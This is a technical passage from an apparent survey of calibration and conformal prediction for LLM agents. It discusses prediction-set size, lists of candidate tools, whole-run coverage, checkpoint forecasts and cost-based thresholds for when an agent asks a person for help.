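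A simpler remedy is to report set size as a share of K. When each decision has one right action, the average share is also the coverage that random sets of the same sizes would achieve. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, report shares for two tasks in which experts often disagree, choosing a tutoring strategy and predicting reviewers' scores for scientific papers. With a target of 95% coverage, the sets held on average 77% of the tutoring strategies, and 64% and 47% of the possible scores in two collections of papers. Random sets of the same sizes would have covered the labelled tutoring strategy about 77% of the time, so 95% coverage on that task is only about 18 percentage points better than chance.

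Such wide sets can make a system's replies worse if it relies on them. In the tutoring task, Daheim and Gurevych tried choosing the reply that would be best under the least favourable strategy in the set. More than half of the sets included the strategies of replying generically and giving away the solution, so the system took those into account when choosing. Its replies scored 0.809 on an automatic measure of teaching quality, compared with 0.858 for ordinary sampled replies.

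The share measures how much the agent has ruled out, but when K is very large, even a set with a small share can contain too many options to use. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) built sets of candidates for the next token written by Gemma 2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The sets had 91.2% coverage and contained 847 tokens on average. That is only 0.3% of the vocabulary and far better than chance, but no user could choose from 847 options.

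### What limits the size of a set

If the confidences add up to 1, the fixed cut-off of 0.21 limits the set to four actions, whatever the value of K, because five would need a total of at least 1.05. In general, a cut-off of c admits at most 1/c actions, rounded down. This limit does not apply to stated percentages, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found can add up to well over 100%.

A longer list doesn't raise this ceiling, but it can leave the set empty. If an agent is equally unsure about four actions, each gets 0.25 and all four pass the cut-off. If a fifth action looks just as good, each gets 0.20 and none passes, even though the agent is only slightly less certain. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) accordingly treats the empty set as an exception to the rule that smaller sets are better.

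A longer list can also stop the agent from asking before the list is long enough to empty the set. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.62 to cancelling Tuesday's meeting and 0.30 to cancelling Thursday's. A developer then gives the office assistant 46 more calendar functions, and the model gives each a weight of 0.02. This raises the total weight from 1 to 1.92, so after rescaling, Tuesday has a confidence of 0.32 and Thursday 0.16. Only Tuesday is above the 0.21 threshold, so the assistant cancels that meeting without asking, although Tuesday is still only about twice as likely as Thursday.

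The mistake is keeping the old cut-off of 0.21, which the tester chose from cases with short lists. The new cases are not exchangeable with those. Recalibrating on long lists lowers the cut-off, because the right actions in the labelled cases now have lower confidences. If every confidence shrank by the same factor of 1.92, the new cut-off would be 0.11, and the assistant would again keep both meetings and ask. The ceiling on set size would also rise from four actions to nine. In real requests, the confidences won't all shrink equally, and where the extra functions are plausible choices, some of them will get into the sets.

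Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, reports set sizes for the same models on MMLU, which has four options, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten. An option's confidence was its share of 20 sampled answers, and the error level was 10%. The figures in brackets are the set sizes divided by K, the number of options.

| Model | Average set, 4 options | Average set, 10 options |
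|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.98 (50%) | 6.00 (60%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.98 (50%) | 6.58 (66%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.94 (74%) | 7.86 (79%) |

Llama's prediction sets tripled in size, but as a share of the options they grew only from 50% to 60%. That increase in share may not come from the larger number of options, because MMLU-Pro also has harder questions.

In the same results, Llama's sets on MMLU averaged 0.89 answers at an error level of 40%, so at least 11% of them were empty. An average near 1 can come from a mixture of empty sets and sets of two, as well as from models settling on one answer, which is how Ye describes most models at this error level. Testers should report the share of empty sets separately, and an agent should treat an empty set as a reason to ask.

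The cumulative rule adds actions until their total confidence reaches a calibrated level. It has no limit below K on set size, so a long tail of unlikely candidates can make its sets very large. Kotla and Kotla used this rule, and calibration set the level at 98.47%. The ten most likely tokens usually held most of the probability, but reaching 98.47% took hundreds more.

To shrink the sets, they removed 78% of the vocabulary, mostly tokens that had never received a probability above 0.00001. The average set fell to 142 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. On an average question, about 3,200 tokens were above that level, so the original sets, with a median of 612 tokens, should have contained hardly any of the removed ones. They then also sharpened the probabilities and reported sets of 4.3 tokens with 89.7% coverage. Sharpening without trimming gave only 76.4% coverage,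 although a properly recalibrated stopping point should have kept it near 90%. The figure of 847 is solid enough as a warning about long lists, but the method for shrinking the sets needs another test.

### Longer lists of tools and actions

The closest experiments on agents vary the number of tools the model can choose from. Repantis and colleagues pooled 370 tools from a function-calling benchmark, ranked them for each request with a keyword search, and showed the top-ranked ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose exactly one. They compared fixed lists of one and five tools with lists whose length a small trained program chose for each request.

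| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Right choice if listed | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The 93.1% and 87.1% accuracies come from different sets of requests, so the drop may not mean that extra tools confuse the model. The five-tool lists included the right tool for some harder requests where the shorter lists omitted it, and those requests lower the average. The 78 requests for which the search ranked the right tool first give a fairer comparison, because every list included that tool. On these requests, accuracy was 100% with one tool, where no mistake was possible, 96.2% with the variable lists, and 94.9% with five tools. The last two figures differ by about one request.

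The effect may be larger when the right tool isn't the obvious one. On 23 requests where the search ranked the right tool between second and fifth, Claude chose correctly 60.9% of the time from five tools, and 76.8% of the time from variable-length lists that contained the right tool. But the variable-length lists contained it for only 62% of these requests, so Claude still made more right choices overall with the longer, five-tool lists.

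Much longer lists reduce accuracy more. *The 99% Success Paradox*, by some of the same researchers, reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points as the number of items shown rose from 10 to 100, even though the longer lists nearly always included a relevant one. If an agent's confidence stayed the same over that range, its calibration error would grow by about the same amount. Neither paper measured confidence, so this is a guess.

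Extra actions may do no harm if they are plainly useless. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with 780 million parameters to walk to objects in a simulated room. They gave it three, six or nine actions, of which only turning left, turning right and going forward were useful. The others included "sleep" and "think". The number of actions made no difference to how fast the language model learned, while agents without its prior knowledge of language learned more slowly with longer lists. The experiment varied only K, but it measured success during training, not calibration or coverage. Also, "sleep" is easy to rule out when the goal is to reach a door.

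Few studies vary only the number of candidate actions, K, and the evidence is thinnest on how an agent's calibration error and set size change as K grows. A tester can measure this with existing labelled decisions. For each decision, the tester would keep the right action and its serious rivals in every version, add other actions at random to reach 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidates, and shuffle the order each time. The tester would then compute the top action's calibration error at each K, recalibrate the cut-off at each K on separate cases, and compare set sizes at equal coverage. A second series that adds only plausible rivals would separate the effect of a longer list from that of a harder choice.

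### Lists that omit the right action

A search that shortens the list of tools will sometimes remove the right one. Confidences that add up to 1 over the remaining tools can't account for this, because they only compare those tools with each other. Suppose an agent has an average confidence of 0.87 and is right 87% of the time when the right tool is on its list, as Claude was with five tools. If the list includes that tool for 84% of requests, the agent is right only 73% of the time overall. If it is just as confident when the tool is missing, its calibration error is 0.14, but the error would be zero in a test that always lists the right tool.

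Shortening the list of candidate actions can also lower coverage. Kotla and Kotla prove that if the list contains the right action with probability p, and the sets have coverage of 1 − e when it does, then overall coverage is at least (1 − e) × p. With 90% coverage when the right action is listed and p = 0.95, the guarantee falls to 85.5%. To restore it to 90%, the tester has to calibrate for 94.7% coverage in those cases. If p is below 0.90, no cut-off can achieve 90% overall coverage.

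The value of p has to come from data, and finding no omissions in a sample doesn't prove that p is 1. Kotla and Kotla found the true token on their shortened list in all 1,000 test cases, but the underlying omission rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

The alternative is to calibrate on all the labelled cases and give an infinite score to those with no right candidate. If there are m such cases among N, a finite cut-off exists only for error levels of at least (m + 1)/(N + 1). With 19 labelled requests and an error level of 10%, this allows at most one such case. Mouzouni proves more generally that when the share of unsolvable cases exceeds the error level, no finite cut-off will reach the target once there is enough data, and the system has to abstain on some requests.

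*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on six sets of open-ended questions with five models, sampling 20 answers per question. Coverage usually missed the target when the requested error level was below the share of questions with no acceptable sample, and was close to the target or better when the requested level was above that share. Sampling more answers lowered the limit, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Similarly, when an agent writes its own candidate actions, a few more proposals may supply a missing action, but a long list mostly adds computation and competing options. At some point, adding a "none of these" option with its own confidence is more useful than adding another proposal.

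### Near-duplicate actions

Candidates with the same effect split the confidence that one of them would have had alone. Suppose the assistant's list offers three ways to cancel Tuesday's meeting: delete the entry, decline it for everyone, and mark it as cancelled. If all three send the same notices and leave the calendar in the same state, the 0.62 confidence for Tuesday's meeting splits into three parts of about 0.207, while Thursday's meeting keeps its 0.30. Cancelling Thursday's meeting is now the top action and the only one above the cut-off of 0.21, so the assistant does it without asking, even though its total confidence for Tuesday's meeting is still about twice as high.

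With only two versions, each would get 0.31, and the set would contain three actions. The assistant would then ask the user to choose among three options, two of which are the same.

Wang and colleagues found that a model splits its confidence in the same way when several different actions are correct, and a longer list of candidates will often contain more correct actions.

Duplicate candidates, meaning those with the same effect, should be merged and their confidences added before any cut-off is applied. K should then be the number of actions left after merging, since counting duplicates also distorts the chance level. Li, Hu and colleagues merged answers with a sentence similarity above 0.9, which consistently reduced their set sizes. Actions need to be matched by effect rather than sentence similarity, as they are when a tester labels them.

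Having the model score a fixed list instead of writing freely also helps. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested models that answer questions about another model's internal workings, here by identifying a secret word it was hiding. In free text, the models often gave generic answers such as "password", each of which takes probability away from the right word. When they scored 20 candidate words instead, accuracy rose for every model and confidence was well calibrated without any correction. Even when none of 20 free-text answers had named the secret word, scoring the list identified it about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This works only because the list always contained the secret word and had no duplicates.

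### When K changes from step to step

An office assistant may have four candidate actions after finding two meetings with Sam, and fifty when it must choose a recipient from the address book. A single error figure for the whole test combines these different decisions, so overconfidence in some can cancel out underconfidence in others, as happened in Khan and Misri's pooled questions. A tester can avoid this by reporting the top-action error separately for short, medium and long lists.

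Coverage can also be good overall but poor on long lists of candidate actions. Using a separate cut-off for each range of K solves this problem if each range has enough labelled decisions.

If there are too few labelled cases, the tester can make the cut-off depend on K, the number of candidates. The agent then keeps an action if its confidence is at least t/K, rather than at least 0.21 for every K. Here t is the smallest acceptable ratio of an action's confidence to an even split, 1/K. With t = 1.1, the cut-off is 0.275 for four candidates and 0.022 for fifty. The tester finds t from labelled cases as before, but uses K times the confidence of the right action instead of the confidence itself. The usual proof still applies because K is known before the agent chooses. The drawback is that a cut-off of 0.022 can admit up to 45 actions. If the model concentrates its confidence on a few actions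 even in long lists, a fixed cut-off will give smaller sets, so it is worth comparing both on held-out decisions.

To find the coverage expected by chance, the tester should compute the share of candidates kept at each step and then average those shares. Suppose an agent keeps two of two candidates at one step and two of fifty at the next. Random sets of those sizes would contain the right action 100% of the time at the first step and 4% of the time at the second, which averages 52%. Dividing the four kept actions by all 52 candidates would instead give 8%, which understates the chance level and makes the agent look highly selective.

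## Measuring uncertainty over a run of many actions

Coverage can be much lower over a whole run than at single steps. If an agent's prediction sets contain a correct action at 95% of steps, and the misses are independent, the sets contain one at every step in only about 60% of ten-step runs and 21% of thirty-step runs.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts a run as covered only if the set at every step contains the right label. This whole-run coverage can't be worked out from step coverage alone. With 95% coverage at each of ten steps, it could be as high as 95%, if all the misses fall in the same few runs, or as low as 50%, if no run has more than one miss. A tester could require 99.5% coverage at each step, which guarantees at least 95% whole-run coverage over ten steps however the misses are distributed. But an error level of 0.5%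 requires at least 199 labelled cases, and the tester has to know in advance how long the runs will be.

### Why step confidences do not multiply

Multiplying the calibrated confidences for each step can also give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

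For two steps with chances p₁ and p₂ of being right, and a correlation of ρ between them,

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the office assistant has a 0.8 chance of cancelling the right meeting with Sam, and the user then asks it to move "the other one". It moves the right meeting exactly when it has cancelled the right one, so ρ is 1 and the chance that both steps are right is 0.8. If the steps were independent, that chance would be 0.64.

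Multiplying the probabilities for each step gives the exact chance that every step is right if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps being right. In this example, the product is 0.8 × 1. An agent can't easily report these conditional probabilities, because it may not know whether its earlier steps were right. Using the product as the chance that the run succeeds also assumes that one wrong step ruins the run, which is false if an assistant catches its mistake and restores the meeting before anyone has read the notice.

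Overconfidence at single steps can distort a forecast for a whole run more than ignoring the links between steps does. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, chains of four unrelated questions. Its confidence in an answer averaged 0.90–0.98, depending on the condition, but only 73–79% of its answers were right. Multiplying the confidences gave a forecast that it would get 65–91% of the chains entirely right, but it got 29–42%. For mathematics problems answered in one conversation, the product of the confidences was 0.84, the product of the actual accuracies was 0.37, and the true success rate was 0.42. Overconfidence therefore raised the forecast by 0.47, while ignoring the links between steps lowered it by only 0.05.

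Dependence between steps has little effect when the questions are unrelated. The effect was larger in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which each action changes what the agent sees next. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step accuracies over the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step. Over 50 steps, the product was 14%, and 27% of runs had no wrong step.

### Forecasts at checkpoints

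A tester can avoid multiplying altogether by asking the agent, at each step, how likely the whole run is to succeed. Hathidara trained agents to report this quantity. Lin and colleagues propose a way to score it, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A checkpoint is a step at which the tester records a forecast. The tester pairs each forecast with the final outcome of its run, sorts the pairs from all steps into bins by forecast, and computes

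TC-ECE = sum over bins of w × |average forecast − share of successes|

where w is the share of all checkpoints that fall in the bin. The only labels it needs are the final outcomes.

The choice of checkpoints must not depend on the forecasts. If the agent stops whenever its forecast is low, it removes its later checkpoints from the test, so the tester should switch off this stopping rule or correct for it. Long runs also contribute more checkpoints than short ones, so Lin and colleagues report a second version in which every run has equal weight.

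The first test used 300 HotpotQA questions. Qwen2.5-32B had up to six steps to search for articles and answer, and at each step it forecast its chance of success, which gave 954 checkpoints. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. TC-ECE was 0.125, but the forecasts were too high at some steps and too low at others. The signed gap in the table is the average forecast minus the share of runs that succeeded.

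| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs reaching the step | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Average forecast | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Share that succeeded | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

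The agent did become less confident after step 3, but its chance of success fell much faster. Most runs ended at step 3, and those that went on were mostly failing. Only 15 runs reached step 6 and two of them succeeded, so the estimate of the gap between confidence and success rate there is imprecise. Still, the gap clearly rose, from an average of −0.096 over the first two steps to +0.286 over the last three (95% interval for the difference, 0.25 to 0.51).

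Recalibrating with isotonic regression on all the checkpoints together cut the pooled error, TC-ECE, to 0.028, but the gap at step 6 grew from 0.320 to 0.414. The first three steps supply 855 of the 954 checkpoints, so they largely determine the correction. Low forecasts at step 1 were usually too pessimistic, and the correction raised low forecasts at every step. At step 6 it raised the average forecast from 0.45 to 0.55, although only 13% of those runs succeeded.

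Reporting the worst calibration error at any single step is an unreliable way to detect such a drift, because small groups inflate the error. In this test, the worst step with at least 30 checkpoints had an error of 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled figure, but when Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster on the same checkpoints, the typical ratio was 2.2. The 30-checkpoint minimum also excluded steps 5 and 6, where the gap was largest. The signed gap needs fewer runs and shows the direction of the error, so a tester should report it for every step, along with the number of runs.

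A stronger model did not give better forecasts. Lin and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 71.7% of the same questions correctly. Its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice Qwen's. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 at early checkpoints and 0.608 at late ones, though there were only 13 late checkpoints.

### A baseline that knows only the step number

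Failing runs tend to last longer, so the step number alone can help predict the outcome. Lin and colleagues tested this by fitting a logistic regression using only the step number. On Qwen's HotpotQA runs, the regression had a TC-ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.125 and 0.59 for the stated forecasts. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's runs averaged only 2.7 steps, too few for the step number to be useful (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated forecasts ranked runs significantly better, despite being poorly calibrated.

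The baseline must not use a run's final length, because nobody knows it while the run is in progress. Adding it raised AUROC on Qwen's runs from 0.56 to 0.65, because 77% of three-step runs succeeded and only 13% of those that reached the limit did.

ALFWorld was a harder test, with up to 50 steps per task. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51% of 512 runs, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 32% of 416.

| Model | Forecast | TC-ECE | AUROC |
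|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated by the agent | 0.209 | 0.533 |
| | Stated, then recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.549 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated by the agent | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| | Stated, then recalibrated | under 0.001 | 0.498 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.768 |

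Predicting success from the number of steps taken did better on both measures than using the agents' own forecasts. Llama's forecasts ranked outcomes worse than chance, since higher forecasts tended to accompany failure. Recalibration then reduced Llama's TC-ECE to almost zero by changing nearly every forecast to about 0.11, the success rate averaged over checkpoints.

The drift towards overconfidence was larger than on HotpotQA. Qwen's gap went from −0.117 over the first ten steps to +0.420 over the last ten, and Llama's went from +0.301 to +0.832. Yet at the late steps both agents were underconfident about individual actions, Qwen by 0.31 on average and Llama by 0.13. Confidence in the next action and confidence in the run therefore need separate tests. Part of the underconfidence probably comes from lenient labelling, which counted a step as right if it took the agent no further from the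 goal. About 96% of Llama's steps met that standard.

According to the step labels, in runs with an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and the agents' confidence in the wrong action averaged 0.86 and 0.84. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Even so, only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Hard tasks would also produce more errors and more failures, so the effect of one early mistake is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

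### Scoring a finished run

A score at the end of the run is early enough for some purposes, such as deciding which of the assistant's finished reports to check before sending them out.

The simplest method takes a confidence score for each action and combines the scores by a fixed rule, such as the average or the minimum. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested such rules with five models on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and function-calling tasks from another benchmark. The choice of rule could make a useful score misleading. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average probability of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.73, while the probability of the first action alone had an AUROC of 0.23. No rule was reliable in every setting. For GPT-4o mini, the confidence of the least confident action had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks,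 though only 12 of the telecom runs succeeded. Of 240 combinations of model, task set, score and rule, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

Asking the model afterwards whether the run had succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the function-calling tasks, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline bookings. Agreement with three repeated runs was often the best signal of success.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses labelled runs to learn how to combine confidence across steps. The method computes 48 features from the token probabilities of the whole run. They describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run and its steps. A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success. One version uses a penalty that drops the less useful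 features, which suits small data sets. The table compares that version with two simpler scores on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard expert questions). Each cell gives calibration error, then AUROC.

| Confidence score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probability at last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
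| Features of the whole run | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

The features clearly helped to separate good runs from bad ones on SimpleQA and GPQA. The most dramatic result, the drop in calibration error on HLE, is less impressive than it looks. The agent appears to have solved only around one HLE question in ten. Temperature scaling could not have corrected high confidences there, because it cannot lower them below 0.5, but a logistic regression can shift every score down to 0.1. Platt scaling could have done the same without any new features, and would have been a fairer comparison. The AUROC on HLE, 0.644, was barely better than that of the simpler scores.

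A trained combination may not carry over to other tasks. The version trained on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 of one trained on HotpotQA, but its error on GPQA was 0.304. When Zhang and colleagues trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE, calibration error was 0.504, but AUROC was 0.645, the same as with training on HLE. The scores still ranked runs equally well but were poorly calibrated, so a modest number of labelled runs from the new task might be enough to recalibrate them. Training on seven data sets and testing on GAIA gave a calibration error of 0.118, better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA, but a lower AUROC, 0.647 against 0.686.

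Like the probe of Mammen and colleagues, this method scores a run only after the last action, but it needs only token probabilities.

### Prediction sets for a whole run

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage of whole runs if the tester calibrates on runs instead of single decisions. KnowNo, the robot planner of Ren and colleagues, scores each labelled run as 1 minus the planner's lowest confidence in a correct action. If the confidences in the correct actions of a three-step run are 0.91, 0.34 and 0.77, the run's score is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66. The tester finds the cut-off from these scores in the usual way, and the agent applies the same cut-off at every step.

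The proof extends the single-step argument by giving each run one score, the lowest confidence the agent assigns to a right action in that run. Every set in the run contains the right action exactly when this score reaches the cut-off. If the labelled runs and the new run are exchangeable, the argument about ranks applies to these scores as before, however the steps within a run depend on each other. The agent doesn't need to know later steps to build each set, because the tester fixes the cut-off before the run.

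Under certain conditions, this guarantee still holds when the agent asks for help. Every action in the labelled runs is correct. In use, the agent stays on such a path as long as its sets contain the correct action, because it either takes that action or hears it from the person it asks. It can leave the path only if a set omits the correct action, and calibration limits the share of runs in which that happens.

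When several actions are right at a step, the labelled run follows the one with the highest confidence, and the proof requires the person to choose that one too. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options by confidence and ask the person to choose the first acceptable one. But if the office assistant offers two suitable meeting times, the user may prefer the second, and the later steps then follow a path that the calibration did not include.

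Ren and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, but the prompt revealed only some of those tastes. They ran 50 trials with a target of 75%.

| Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Average set size | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Simple thresholding | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
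| Never asks | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 | 0 |

The result agrees with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because 50 trials leave a standard error of 6 percentage points. KnowNo asked for help in 92% of trials, although the planner got 41% right without help. The result also shows why *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* separates how often runs contain a miss from how often agents escalate. Here about a quarter of plans were wrong, and nearly every trial included a question. While an agent is in use, its operator can count the questions but not the misses, because counting misses requires the labels.

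Long runs make the sets larger, because one difficult step determines the score of the whole run. With ten independent steps, 90% coverage of runs requires about 99% coverage of steps, so the cut-off has to be low enough to include nearly every correct action, even those in which the agent had little confidence. Ren and colleagues also spent about four hours labelling the 400 calibration runs, well over twice as long as labelling the same number of single decisions.

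### Navigation through unfamiliar buildings

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, applied run-level calibration to agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. These agents are smaller neural networks, not large language models. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to moving to each neighbouring viewpoint and to stopping.

ENCP, short for episode-normalized conformal prediction, also scores a run by its worst step, but first adjusts for how sure the policy is. If p is the policy's probability for the right action and m is its highest probability for any action, the simplest version of the step score is

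(1 − p) / (2 − m)

The adjustment keeps more actions when no action is clearly the most probable. With a calibrated limit of 0.6, it keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.34 when the top action has a probability of 0.9, but lowers that threshold to 0.04 when the top action has a probability of 0.4.

The researchers compared ENCP with ordinary calibration, which pools all the steps as if they were independent. They calibrated both methods in buildings that the policies had seen in training and tested them in new ones. For the DUET policy at a 90% target, the pooled method's sets contained the right action at 85.4% of steps and averaged 2.6 actions. ENCP's sets contained it at 96.5% of steps and averaged 6.7 actions. At a 70% target, the pooled method's sets contained only the policy's top-ranked action, which was right at 60.8% of steps.

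The 96.5% is the average share of steps covered, not the share of runs covered in full. For step coverage alone, ENCP is not obviously better. On another policy, HAMT, pooled calibration with a 90% target covered 88.3% of steps with 2.4 actions per set, and ENCP with an 80% target covered 88.8% with 3.1 actions per set. Most of the improvement came from larger sets. Unlike pooled calibration, ENCP also provides a guarantee for complete runs, provided the test runs resemble the calibration runs.

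When Feliren and colleagues randomly split runs from the same pool of buildings into calibration and test sets 300 times, average whole-run coverage stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. But whole-run coverage fell below the target in five of six combinations of policy and task set when they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones. Step coverage was above its target throughout, so a tester who reported only step coverage would have missed the failure. An office assistant calibrated on one company's calendars could fail in the same way at another company.

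### How help changes the rest of the run

Feliren and colleagues also simulated DUET asking for help when its set was too large. A program with the full map then supplied the right action, which DUET carried out instead of its own choice.

| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
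| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The agent clearly did better when it asked for help, but the simulated helper always gave correct directions, and a person would sometimes make mistakes. The simulation also lacks a comparison with an agent that asks equally often but at random steps. Perfect directions at a third of all steps would raise success however the agent chose those steps, so the table doesn't show how well set size identifies the steps where help matters. The researchers tried the size limits on the same runs they used for testing, and the same limit would give a different ask rate with another policy.

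ENCP's coverage guarantee does not extend to these assisted runs, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. In the calibration runs, the agent followed the routes its policy chose, including wrong turns. If the helper corrects the agent at step 3, the agent reaches a room at step 4 that it would not have entered alone, and all its later observations change too. Coverage might rise because the agent is now on the right route, or fall because the agent is in situations that its own choices rarely produced. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on paths of right actions, and accurate help keeps the agent on those paths.

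Coverage can fall sharply when an agent's policy changes. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) kept a predictive model and its environment fixed and changed only the policy that chose the actions. Under the largest policy change, prediction sets built for 90% coverage contained the true outcome only 55.0% of the time. Coverage returned to about 91% when they gave more weight to the calibration cases that the new policy was more likely to produce. Their sets predicted what would happen next, not which action was right, so the drop need not be as large for an agent that asks for help.

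Weighting is hard to apply to an office assistant because the tester would have to estimate how often users' answers lead to each situation. It is simpler to fix the cut-off, collect new runs with help switched on, and count how many succeed. If the tester then changes the cut-off, the assistant will ask for help at different points, so the tester has to collect and count new runs.

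## Setting the point at which the agent asks or defers

An agent with a confidence score still needs a threshold below which it asks the user or defers. The best threshold depends mainly on how much worse a mistake is than getting help.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Suppose a question costs the user 1 unit of time and annoyance, and a wrong cancellation costs 4. If the office assistant's action has probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × 4 on average. Asking costs 1, provided the user answers correctly. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × 4 is at most 1, which means when p is at least 0.75. In general, the agent should act when

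confidence ≥ 1 − (cost of help / cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives a calibrated agent the lowest expected loss. The threshold is a special case of the formula from Subramani and colleagues, with a value of 0 for executing a right call, −4 for executing a wrong one, and −1 for holding back either.

The assistant's confidence that it should cancel Tuesday's meeting is 0.62. Acting would therefore have an expected loss of 1.52, which is more than the loss from asking, so the assistant should ask. If nobody else were invited and the loss from a mistake were only 2, the threshold would be 0.50 and the assistant should cancel the meeting. If the notices went to an important client and the loss from a mistake were 20, the threshold would be 0.95. An agent therefore needs different thresholds for different kinds of action.

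Rough estimates of loss are often good enough. If the true loss from a mistake is 5 and the tester assumes 4, the threshold is 0.75 instead of 0.80. The agent then acts on some decisions where it should ask, but the expected loss on each is at most 0.25 units higher than if it had asked.

### What calibration error costs

If the assistant is overconfident by 0.15, it reports 0.80 on a decision that it gets right 65% of the time. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so it acts. The expected loss is 0.35 × 4 = 1.40, compared with 1.00 for asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that a constant bias has the same effect as moving the threshold, so this assistant acts whenever its true chance of being right is at least 0.60.

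The same overconfidence costs nothing on decisions far from the threshold, because it doesn't change what the agent does:

| True chance of being right | Reported confidence | Agent's choice | Better choice | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | Ask | Ask | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | Act | Ask | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | Act | Ask | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Act | Act | 0 |

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves a general version of this. At the cost-based threshold, a wrong estimate increases the cost only if the estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. The average increase is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimate and the true probability.

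ECE can therefore rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, half with a true chance of being right of 0.40 and half with 0.80, and is overconfident by 0.15 on all of them. Its ECE is 0.15, but its overconfidence causes no loss. A second agent is perfectly calibrated on 90 decisions and reports 0.80 on ten that it gets right 65% of the time. Its ECE is 0.015, but its overconfidence causes a loss of 4 units. A tester who knows the threshold should look at the signed gap between confidence and accuracy just above and just below it.

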